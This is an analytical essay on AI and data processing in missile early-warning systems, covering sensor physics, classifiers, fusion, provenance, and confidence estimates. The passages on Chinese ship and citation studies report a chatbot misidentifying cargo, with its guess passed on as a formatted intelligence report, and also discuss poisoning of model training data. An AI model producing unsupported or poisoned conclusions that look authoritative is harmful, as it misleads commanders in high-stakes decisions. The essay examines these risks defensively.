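To a warning satellite 36,000 km up, a missile appears as a dot of heat. SBIRS satellites can sweep large areas and also concentrate on a smaller one, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Each observation records the dot's brightness, and repeated observations produce a curve that climbs as the missile rises out of the thick lower air, dips when a spent stage drops away and drops sharply at burnout. The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) adds that fuel and engine design affect the temperature of the exhaust, giving a missile a recognisable signature.

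The dot is also very bright. Brightness at the sensor is E = I/r², where I is the power the plume sends toward the satellite and r is the distance. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) assumes 10⁷ watts per steradian for an intercontinental missile and sensor noise equal to 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre. At 35,800 km the plume then delivers 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ watts per square metre, about 780,000 times the noise. This modelled figure leaves out clouds, sunlight and the warm Earth behind the missile, but it makes sensor noise a poor explanation for a false launch report.

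By the same calculation, the hot skin of an SR-71 spy plane is 100,000 times fainter but still registers at about eight times the noise. A sensor that can detect an aircraft can also detect many other warm objects. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

An analyst cannot tell from the curve where the missile will land, because the missile can still change course while its engines burn. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) notes this in explaining why interception is difficult at this stage. A single satellite also measures only the direction to the missile, so finding its position takes a second satellite or an assumption about its path.

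Radar measures an object's distance from the echo's delay and its approach speed from the change in the echo's frequency. The object's rotation adds smaller frequency changes, known as its micro-Doppler signature. Warheads spin to stay stable and wobble slowly, while decoys and debris tumble, according to *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images*. The signature also depends on the viewing angle, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) built into the signatures they used to train two image-recognition networks in *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle*.

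The remaining readings describe the equipment: detector temperatures, calibration dates, error counts on the communication lines, and whether a test is running. They help an officer decide how much to trust the other data. A working test indicator would have immediately explained the 1979 alarm.

### From readings to a label

The warning centres' code is secret, but published designs and standard methods show the usual steps in processing sensor data. Each step removes information that an officer who doubts a warning might want.

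A program first compares every point in the image with a threshold and drops the fainter ones. Designers often fix the false-alarm rate and accept the detection rate that results. The satellite calculation above uses a false-alarm rate of one in a million. At that rate, a sensor with a million detector elements would produce about one false detection per image, so the software also has to look for the same dot in later images. The program might not pass on the faint points or the surrounding scene, including any cloud that was reflecting the Sun.

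A tracking program then links the separate detections into a track. One simple method is the α-β filter, which *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch* (Eckert, 2020) applied to simulated missile data with simulated radar noise. The program predicts the next position from the last position and speed, x′ = x + vΔt. It then takes the new measurement z and calculates the miss, r = z − x′. It corrects the position to x′ + αr and the speed to v + (β/Δt)r, where α and β set how much one measurement can shift the estimate. The program outputs the corrected positions and speeds as the track. It usually leaves out the misses, even though a run of large ones suggests that it has merged two objects or is following something that isn't there.

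Next, developers have to fit the track to the classifier, because many neural networks need inputs of a fixed length and real tracks vary in length. Dichter warns in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* that cutting a long track may remove valuable observations, and that thinning it out may miss important movements.

*Res-LK-SLR* (2024), a classifier for dots in infrared images, discards sensor data even though it was designed to lose little. The program finds the brightest moment in an object's brightness curve and keeps only that reading and the 1,000 on either side. It then averages each reading with its neighbours, seven at a time, unless the reading is more than 2.5 times the local average. A single reading three times as bright as its neighbours is therefore cut to about 1.3 times their brightness, which could remove evidence of a glint of sunlight. The network reduces the 2,001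 remaining values to eight segments with 128 numbers each, and then to 14 scores, one for each type of object. An officer would see the name of the type with the highest score.

Sensor data can be fused after classification or before it. In a design that Silberman (1998) described for missile interceptors, each sensor's classifier makes its own decision with a stated probability of error, and another program combines the decisions. When fusion comes first, one network processes all the channels together and gives one answer, so there are no separate decisions for each sensor. Some systems also add information from outside the sensors. Saltini and colleagues describe tools that compare tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether an alert is genuine. That can be sensible, but an officer may then take a result based partly on someone's expectations for a measurement.

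The last step decides what appears on the screen. Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). (These figures imply about five real events a month, fewer than the world's space launches, so one figure must be imprecise or "real" must be defined narrowly.) The Space Force therefore paid for a machine-learning filter, the Northrop Grumman software mentioned earlier, and planned to accept it by early 2025.

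Accounts of the filter differ on whether operators would see the tracks it judges false. Sodders describes it as a way to reduce the false events that operators see. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would mark a track as doubtful and still present it to the operator, who would decide. An officer can dispute the software's judgment only if she sees the track. If the filter removed a real missile's track, nothing on her screen would suggest a false dismissal.

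### How well the classifiers perform

Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real event. Discarding no real event is stronger evidence the more real events the trial contained, but she does not give that number. If they were as rare as in daily work, there were about 83, and a filter that misses one real missile in 28 would have a 5% chance of catching them all. The developers may well have included many more than 83.

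Dichter also used real launch data, taken from the public webcasts of 122 launches by three rocket companies, which show altitude and speed once a second. His tool compares a new track with every stored launch using dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one curve in time to match the other as closely as possible. The score is the average squared gap between matched points, and the tool classifies the track by a vote among the three closest launches. It identified both the rocket's maker and its type of flight (suborbital, low orbit or higher) with about 12% error. Most mistakes in the type of flight confused one kind of orbit with another.

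For missile warning, it matters more whether a rocket is going into orbit or coming back down, and the tool told the two apart very well. With 20 seconds of data, it mislabelled none of the suborbital samples. However, those samples came from only nine flights, none of them an attack, and a method that failed on a quarter of such rockets would still get all nine right about 8% of the time. The tool also used the rockets' own measurements, broadcast by the companies, which are cleaner than those a distant radar would collect.

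Most other published work relies on simulation. Sinn's Air Force thesis, *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), uses synthetic images to train networks that find tiny moving objects in satellite pictures. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) bases its predictions on a simulated flight. The practice dates back to at least 1998, when Resch described using simulated infrared curves to train and test a network for spotting warheads. The table compares the studies that report comparable results.

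| Study | Test data | Result | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-track filter, from Sodders | Over 100,000 tracks | 80% of false tracks removed, no real event lost | Real |
| Dichter | 122 launches, resampled 100,000 times | About 12% error | Real, but broadcast by the launch companies |
| *Res-LK-SLR* | 35 objects of 14 types | 32 named correctly (91%) | Simulated |
| Resch | 90 scenarios | 97% of warheads identified; 5% of other objects called warheads | Simulated |

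The third classifier was tested on only 35 objects, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. *Res-LK-SLR* reports a larger problem: classifiers that score very well on simulated data often do noticeably worse in practice. Its simulation adds clouds, stripes and bright specks to reduce the gap, but the paper does not test the network on real targets. An officer is therefore justified in asking for the sensor readings even when the software has a high test score.

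### Two sensors and one model

In the earlier invented example, infrared and radar each err once in 1,000 cases, and a shared fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases makes a joint error about 100 times more likely. A fault in a single model that reads both channels would have the same effect.

The officer sees the same two ticks on the screen whether the infrared and radar channels are independent or share the fault, but radar confirmation is much weaker evidence if they share it. If the channels are independent, a false infrared report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being matched by a false radar report. Assuming radar always detects a real attack, its agreement then multiplies the odds that the attack is real by 1,000. With the shared fault, about one false infrared report in ten is matched, so agreement multiplies the odds by only about ten.

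A single model that reads both channels can create such a fault in several ways. The data-preparation code may mishandle both channels in the same rare conditions. The developers may have trained the model on one simulator whose mistakes affect both the infrared and radar examples, which is a real possibility because so much of the published work is simulated. Or the model may have learned to rely almost entirely on infrared because the plume is so bright, so its "fused" answer amounts to one sensor's evidence. Using two separate models removes the third problem but may leave the other two if one contractor built both.

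Keeping the channels separate is much easier than proving that a shared model is safe, because testing can find common faults but has trouble ruling out rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million cases without a failure. That would take 38 years even if every one of the 6,500 monthly events counted as a test.

Current American plans, at least for the ground software, instead favor fusing sensor data and automating its processing. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article about the FORGE ground system, Sodders writes that the Space Force needs to collect data from old and new satellites and from ground sensors, then fuse them quickly. Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, reports that the service accepted FORGE's second delivery in September 2025 for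 the squadron at Buckley in Colorado. U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes the new software as more accurate and more automated. SciTec, FORGE's supplier, has since added data from another infrared satellite and says it uses AI and machine learning to process data from all orbits in real time.

The company's description does not explain which steps use AI or whether radar data pass through the same models. It does mean that several satellites can indicate the same launch after one set of programs has processed all their data. Officers in 1979 could check the satellites because some data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. Officers today need data that bypass FORGE so they can make the same kind of check, particularly if an attacker or a bad software update has corrupted the system.

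### What an officer could do with raw data

Some writers doubt that anyone could use the sensor readings in time. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that the data are vague and incomplete, that nobody can check the machine's decision in the minutes available, and that staff "can only believe what the machine delivers".

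An officer could not read the whole stream of data during a two-minute crew report. The Pentagon's request for threat-analysis software expects 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). At the lower rate, 40 megabytes would arrive in those two minutes, and an officer reading text at 250 words a minute would get through about three kilobytes.

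Officers in 1979 and 1980 checked the machine in time because they used the sensor data to answer a yes-or-no question. The practical task is to prepare a few such questions in advance and send officers the answers by a separate route.

A small conventional program could do much of this. For each claimed launch, it would check whether at least two satellites recorded heat above a fixed level at that location, whether the heat lasted longer than a flash, whether its source moved like a climbing rocket, and whether any radar that should be tracking the missile by now is doing so. Each check would return "yes", "no" or "too early". The program needs the third answer because a missile on a 10,000 km flight does not come into a radar's view until about eight minutes after launch, and an officer could otherwise mistake an empty radar screen at four minutes for evidence that there was no launch.

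This program would have rejected the displays of 1979 and June 1980 at its first check. In 1983, a second satellite in a different orbit would probably not have picked up the same sunlit clouds, but Petrov had no such comparison. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 would have passed, because it really was a rocket climbing away from its pad and the program can detect a launch but not its purpose.

A check based on simple rules would also make mistakes. Thick cloud can hide the first part of a launch, an enemy might blind a satellite, and a weapon that glides and turns will not fit the rules' assumptions about how weapons move. NORAD's program for catching a repeat of the June 1980 fault failed three days later. So the check should never block a warning, only show the officer when its result differs from the AI's. It also has to read the sensors directly, because using the fused track would mean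 comparing the AI's output with itself.

Harder cases need a specialist beside the console. *Res-LK-SLR* states that experts can classify a target with high confidence from the order of shapes in its infrared curve, even with little data, and it bases its network on that skill. The paper assumes this ability without measuring it, and does not address how experts perform under a two-minute limit. In 1983, people at the Soviet station watched the satellite picture by eye and reported no missile, but the rules ranked them below the computer. A specialist needs a way to record a disagreement, and the duty officer should have to pass it up the chain of command.

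Dichter's method would suit that specialist. It can draw the new track over the most similar stored launch, and it shows how the similarity to each class changes as data arrive. In his example, a track beginning 140 seconds after liftoff matched two kinds of rocket about equally at first, and the classes separated over the next 30 seconds. A specialist who saw that separation would have a concrete reason to reject the label.

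The main display should show each sensor's verdict separately. An officer learns far more from "Infrared: launch, two satellites. Radar: too early. Combined: attack" than from "attack, 97%". But separate classifiers can miss real attacks that a model using both channels together would find. Suppose an event produces a signal twice the size of the typical noise in each channel. Noise alone would exceed that level about 2.3% of the time, so neither channel should raise an alarm. Combining the two equal signals gives one 2.8 times the noise, a level that noise alone would exceed only about 0.23% of the time. The system should therefore run both the separate classifiers and the combined model, and tell the officer when the combined model reports an attack that neither sensor supports alone.

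### Patterns no person can see

According to Military Times, the Pentagon has requested software that can find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone" and send the results to other machines as well as to people. If such software reports an attack based on a pattern that people cannot see, an officer who checks the raw data will find nothing unusual.

When an officer checks the sensor data and finds no sign of an attack, the weight of that finding depends on whether she would have seen a real one. If the software reports a missile in flight, a real missile would have a plume hundreds of thousands of times brighter than the sensor noise, so the absence of a plume in a clear view from an independent satellite is strong evidence against the report. But if the software infers an attack from faint correlations among radar echoes, satellite images and intelligence, she would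 see nothing in those correlations whether or not the attack was real, so seeing nothing does not change the odds.

Neural networks can find patterns in medical images that doctors cannot see, some of them real and some accidental. In 2018 Google researchers reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. The same year, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays could also identify the hospital that took the image, and often did worse on images from other hospitals. A doctor could not have told the real signal from the accidental one by looking at the images. The researchers could because they had the patients' records and images from other hospitals, but no comparable set of nuclear attacks exists for checking a warning system.

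The officer can still ask what else should be true if the launch is real. A particular satellite should show a plume within a minute or two, and a particular radar should have a track by minute nine. Designers can require the software to attach predictions like these to every alert, in terms a person can check. An alert without one should direct sensors to a location and, if necessary, wake more staff, but it should not count as either of the two confirming sources.

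That rule would sometimes delay a true warning. Cruise missiles have faint exhausts and fly low, so satellites and radars may detect them late or not at all, and a hidden pattern might be the only early sign. The delay is easier to accept because most cruise missiles are slow. At airliner speed, one launched from 1,000 km away takes more than an hour to arrive. A ballistic missile takes less than eight minutes, but its brighter plume makes it easier to detect.

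## Tracing where an assessment came from

Sensor readings help an officer only if she can tell that they came from sensors. A provenance record would have marked the simulated attack of 1979 as a test, and an officer who doubted the warning could have traced it back step by step to where the error entered. American intelligence rules have required analysts to cite their sources in finished reports since 2007, but readers of those reports usually have time to look up a footnote, while a warning crew has to get the same information in a few seconds.

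### What the record has to hold

The table lists the entries a warning officer could use, with a case for each.

| Entry | Question it answers | Where it has mattered, or could | On the warning display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and measurement times | Which instruments detected this, and how long ago? | In June 1980 SAC's screen credited radars that had tracked nothing | Yes |
| Live, test or exercise input | Is this happening? | The test data of 1979 | Yes |
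| Software and model version | Has something changed lately? | Petrov distrusted a system that had entered service the year before | Yes, with days in service |
| Processing steps | What did the software drop, merge or smooth? | The Space Force filter for false tracks | No, but a specialist can open it |
| Outside information | Did intelligence or a forecast raise the score? | Fusion tools that consult intelligence databases | Only if the software used any |
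| Human edits | Who changed a label or a score, and when? | An officer who raises the confidence from medium to high | Only if someone made one |
| Generative AI | Did a language model draw a conclusion or write the text? | The false report on a Chinese ship, described below | Only if it did |
| Shared sources | Do two confirmations go back to one origin? | Two satellites whose data pass through one program | Yes |

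The entries marked "yes" fit on one line. For an ordinary launch, it might read "LIVE; infrared from two satellites, nine seconds old; model 4.2, day 31; radar from a separate source", which takes about four seconds to read. But the Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month average about nine an hour, and people stop noticing a line that looks the same that often. The display should therefore keep the line grey and highlight only unusual entries, such as a model installed yesterday or two reports from the same source.

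Software should mark data as "unknown" when nobody has labelled them "test" or "live". If it defaulted to "live", the 1979 simulation would have appeared as live, and the provenance record would have supported the mistake. The machine that generates simulated data should attach the test label itself, because in March 1980 the label depended on a switch that an operator set wrongly.

### Building the record

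An officer may not have a hand free to write during an alarm, as Petrov found, so software has to keep the record. Each program that handles the data logs what it received, what it did and what it passed on, which engineers call data lineage.

Programs from several contractors may handle one warning, so their records have to be compatible. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for such records. PROV describes everything as an entity (a piece of data), an activity (something that uses or produces data) or an agent (whoever or whatever is responsible), and names the links between them. In a launch report, the satellite's images are an entity. The detection run is an activity that used the images and generated another entity, the track. The classifier's run used the track and generated the label "missile".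 If an officer then raises the confidence from medium to high, she is an agent, and her edit produces a new entity derived from the old one, so the original score stays visible. A program can start at the finished assessment and follow the links back to the satellite.

The record is much less informative when the trail passes through a neural network. It can list every input the network received, but not which of them decided the answer. If a fusion model reads 40 megabytes of data to produce a label, the record traces the label back to all 40 megabytes.

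Lineage shows where data should have come from, and digital signatures show whether anyone has altered them on the way. A program reduces the data to a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, which changes completely if a single digit of the data changes. The sensor's equipment combines the fingerprint with a secret key to make a signature, which any receiver can check with a matching public key. If each later step signs its own output together with the fingerprints of its inputs, a technician can find where an alteration broke the chain.

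The usefulness of a signature depends heavily on where in the chain it is made. If the satellites and radars had signed their data in 1979, the simulated attack would have failed the check, unless someone had copied the sensors' keys into the test equipment to make the test realistic. In June 1980, a signature made before the data reached NORAD's faulty message device would have exposed the stray digits, but one made after it would have certified a false report of an attack by 2,020 missiles.

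Signatures also fail for ordinary technical reasons. Keys expire, clocks drift, and an old satellite may have no equipment for signing, so its ground station has to sign for it. If the software blocked every unsigned warning, an expired key could cause a false dismissal. A safer design would pass the warning on, mark it "unsigned", and require a telephone call to the sensor's crew before counting it as one of the two confirming sources. For a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast, that call might use up the one minute between the crew's report and the last useful order.

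### Two reports from one source

Intelligence officers use the term circular reporting for a claim that comes back to them by another route and looks like confirmation. Suppose that a certain kind of report turns up eight times in ten when an attack is coming and eight times in a hundred when it is not. One such report multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. A second report multiplies them by ten again if it is independent, but adds nothing if it only repeats the first. If there is a one-in-five chance that it is a repeat, it would turn up with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 when an attack is coming and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.264 when it is not, so it multiplies the odds by about three.

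A program can check whether two reports share a source by following the links back from each and comparing the two lists of ancestors. Nearly any two reports will have something in common, if only a network or a clock, so designers have to decide which shared ancestors could put the same error into both, such as a satellite, a human informant or a trained model. An unknown origin should count as possibly shared.

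The model belongs on that list because many analysts now use the same few models. Pentagon staff can access Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok through the site genai.mil, according to Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026). Two analysts in different commands who put the same question to the same chatbot may get the same wrong answer. Their reports will not cite each other, and a search for copied text may find nothing, but a log of which model each analyst used would show the connection.

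The links also have to work forwards, so that a correction reaches everyone who relied on a bad report. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts thought that several people had independently described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that one of them, a defector, was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the report was later used to support the October 2002 intelligence estimate and Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. With forward links, a program could have listed every document that depended on the report. When someone finds a fault in a warning model, the system should likewise trace every assessment that relied on it and send corrections to the people who used them, within minutes.

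### Authentic records of false events

Signatures and lineage can establish that data are authentic, meaning that the right sensor produced them at the stated time and nobody has altered them since. Provenance addresses errors that arise between the sensor and the screen, as in both American alarms, but not those that arise when a sensor accurately records something misleading. The sensor data on the sunlit clouds of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 would have passed every such check.

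An enemy can exploit this by deceiving the sensor without tampering with the software. A decoy warhead returns a real echo, and a transmitter that sends back the radar's own pulse after a delay makes an object appear where none exists. The radar would measure either echo correctly and sign the result. An officer who sees "authentic" might easily read it as "true", so the display should use a narrower word, such as "unaltered".

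Tampering can also happen before the first signature. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code into network-management software from SolarWinds, an American company, before the company signed an update. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which had a valid signature. A learned model can be compromised in a similar way through its training data. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, warns that language models open new routes for poisoning data. If someone corrupts a model's training examples, the record will still show an approved model with the right version number. The trail should therefore extend back to the model's training data, and it should be stored on a separate computer where the warning software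 can add entries but not change them.

A fake video can't make a satellite detect a missile plume, but NORAD's staff also weigh the political situation, and an enemy can fake evidence about that. Soon after the United States struck Iran in early 2026, fake videos of attacks on the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* spread online, and one user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. US Central Command refuted the videos, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. It could do so because the ship was American. A faked order from a foreign leader to his missile forces would be harder to refute, because the people who know the truth would be on the other side. Some cameras now digitally sign their pictures, but most genuine video carries no signature, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that a video is fake.

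Shaw and colleagues point out that an adversary could contact people in nuclear organisations through personal email, texts and calls, which only the target sees and no official record covers. An officer may arrive for her shift already believing something false, and the provenance line on her console will look normal.

A commander who has seen enough fakes may also make the opposite error and reject a real picture, which in missile warning could mean dismissing a warning of a real attack. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

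### Reports that a chatbot helped to write

A few months before Bradley spoke, an analyst in Special Operations Command circulated a false report without any enemy involvement. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report, sent during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites four sources who said that the military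 moved to intercept the ship, and two who said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's role in it.

The evidence comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo really was. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, a boarding would have had to turn into a battle, then a war, then a large nuclear exchange, and the accounts do not show how likely any of those steps was.

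The case is better evidence of how readers lose track of where a report came from. Commanders had learned to trust documents in that format, and the second use of AI presented a chatbot's guess in the same format. An entry reading "cargo identified by a language model, not checked" would have warned the first person who opened it. A log would also settle a disagreement between accounts of the episode. Ynet writes that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it the mixture. An investigator would need to know which is right to decide whether to look for the error in what the software retrieved or in what the analyst supplied.

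A false report that a rival was dispersing its mobile missiles could travel the same way, and NORAD's staff would consider it when a plume appeared. Software already makes forecasts of this kind. Rhombus Power, a contractor that used generative AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine, told Fortune (2024) that it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean launches. An officer who expects a launch will more readily believe an ambiguous signal. That is reasonable if the forecast is good, but she needs to know that it came from software and whether the warning program has already factored it in.

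Jack Shanahan warned of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), several months before the ship incident. He is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. He thinks that banning AI from launching weapons is relatively easy, and that the harder problem begins outside the nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and databases feed them or could do so. An analyst may use a language model for a task unrelated to nuclear weapons. The result goes into a broader assessment, sometimes without attribution, which nuclear planners then use. They won't look for the model's errors because they don't know that a model was involved. In a crisis there may be no time to ask where an assessment came from, so Shanahan wants governments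 to trace these routes in advance.

He also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with SciTec's statement that it uses AI to process data from missile warning satellites. If AI is already in these systems, the argument for tracing its influence applies inside the warning system as well.

Shanahan says leaders should, at a minimum, require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the drafting of nuclear options. This rule would not have covered the ship report, which was about cargo, although he recognises that non-nuclear work can feed into nuclear planning. For the rule to work as he intends, every intelligence report would have to carry the disclosure from the start.

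A label should name the task AI performed, because "AI used" would soon tell readers nothing. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI tools to about three million staff, so almost every report could end up with that label. In the ship case, the error came from identifying the cargo, not from reformatting the text. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a policy paper, discloses its AI use in one sentence that gives the chatbot, the date, the search terms and the years covered. Readers can see that the software searched for publications, and they can repeat the search.

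Software should automatically log what the AI did, since analysts in a hurry to publish may forget to record it, and those who expect criticism may leave it out. Readers might also discount a sound report because it is labeled as AI-generated, which is another reason to specify the AI's role. An entry saying that a person reviewed the text may not mean they checked it carefully. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. A log of which sources the reviewer opened would be better evidence of a review.

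### Citations that do not support the claim

Opening the sources is worthwhile because language models often cite them wrongly. Sometimes a model invents a source, as in the legal briefs Shaw and colleagues mention that cited nonexistent precedents. Software can largely prevent this by attaching links to the documents it retrieved, so the model never writes a reference itself. A real document that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it.

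In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Kevin Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven language models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists judged some 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

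Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, and neither test used intelligence reports, so the rate for a current tool searching classified files could be much lower or higher. A statement can also be true when its citation is wrong. Even a low rate would matter. If 2% of statements lacked support and the errors were independent, a briefing with 50 cited statements would contain at least one unsupported statement 64% of the time. A warning officer with two minutes cannot look for it, so someone has to check the briefing before she uses it as background for judging a warning.

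### Epistemic capture

In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, delivered at the National Press Club in Washington in September, Shanahan (2026) distinguishes automation bias, which he describes as undue confidence in a machine's outputs, from a more insidious risk he calls "epistemic capture". His main message was that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", more than from any authority over weapons. On this reading, an officer with automation bias accepts a particular answer too easily, while a captured officer has no independent picture of the world to check it against.

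A provenance record covers only one assessment, so it does little to show how software has shaped an officer's beliefs over time. Her sense that a rival is preparing for war may come from six months of briefings that software selected and summarised, and she could not list the reports behind it. Warning centres could keep a few analysts who read the original reporting and write their own summary before they see the software's. Where the two differed, the officer would at least know which of her assumptions to question.

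## What a stated confidence level can and cannot mean

An officer will often see a percentage next to the list of sources on a warning display, since buyers such as DIU ask for confidence-scored alerts. "97%" could be the score a model gave its own label, the detector's success rate in past tests, or the probability that an attack is under way. These figures can differ by a factor of thousands for the same event, and the president needs to know the probability of an attack.

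### A score, an error rate and a probability

A neural network that labels a track first gives each possible label a raw number, z. It then converts the raw numbers into shares that add up to one:

share of label i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

If "missile" gets a score of 6 and the only other label gets a 0, the formula gives "missile" a share of 99.8%. The formula does not take into account how often such answers have been right. Training rewards the network for raising the share of the correct label, and long training can push shares towards 100% even after accuracy has stopped improving. The share also applies only to the label, so a missile that Russia fires in an exercise should get a high share for "missile" even though nobody is attacking.

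Error rates describe the detector over many events. The detection rate is the share of real cases that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. Designers choose the alarm threshold, and lowering it raises both rates. Suppose a real launch gives a signal five times the typical noise. With the threshold at four times the noise, the detector catches 84% of launches and raises a false alarm in about one harmless event out of 32,000. With the threshold at three times the noise, it catches 98%, but false alarms are 43 times more common.

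*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, 2026; not the Hays of the Federation of American Scientists study) describes how US Strategic Command handled this trade-off in 2011. According to the instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but "can never" eliminate them. Warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous", while warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Both kinds of warning use the same infrared satellites and some of the same ground stations, so an officer who sees "launch detected" also needs to know which threshold produced it.

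An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) defined a report as false only if it failed the release criteria and the missile did not exist. A report of a nonexistent missile therefore did not count as false if it met every criterion. Sunlit clouds like those of 1983 could have produced such a report. By 2011 the definition had changed, and either fault was enough to make a report false.

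### From an alarm to the probability of an attack

Bayes' rule combines the error rates with the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the warning arrived:

P(attack | alarm) = D·b / (D·b + F·(1 − b)),

where D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and b the base rate. Take an invented detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events. If one event in 10 million is an attack, then 10 million events will contain one attack, which the detector will almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm is therefore about 1% likely to be true. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, the same 10 million events contain 1,000 attacks, of which the detector catches 990, and still about 100 false alarms. An alarm is now about 91% likely to be true.

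The detector is equally good in both cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as "99% accurate", but an officer who read that as a 99% chance of attack would be wrong by a factor of 100 in the first case. Perfecting the detection rate would hardly help, because the 100 false alarms would remain. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that a warning is real from 1% to 9%.

Working with odds is often easier. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of an attack by D/F, or 99,000, whatever the base rate. Radar confirmation multiplies them again, by 1,000 if the two sensors are independent but by only 10 if they have the shared fault described earlier. The table gives the resulting probability of an attack.

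| Base rate | Infrared alarm alone | Radar agrees, independent | Radar agrees, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |

The invented base rates are plausible. At the Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month, one attack in 10 million events means one every 128 years, and one in 10,000 means one about every seven weeks. Over the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, the higher rate would have meant about a one-in-four chance of an attack. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war in that crisis between one in three and even.

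A 1% chance of attack easily justifies telephoning a radar station and may justify waking a general, but it comes nowhere near justifying a launch. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* similarly treats the analyst's choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more as depending on both the updated probabilities and how the crisis is developing.

### Who should set the base rate

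Past warnings do little to establish the base rate of real attacks. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, none of which was an attack. This shows only that attacks probably accounted for fewer than one in 330 such conferences, so it rules out no row in the table. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett write that the probability has received little scholarly attention. They split it into 14 scenarios, partly according to whether a crisis or a conventional war comes first.

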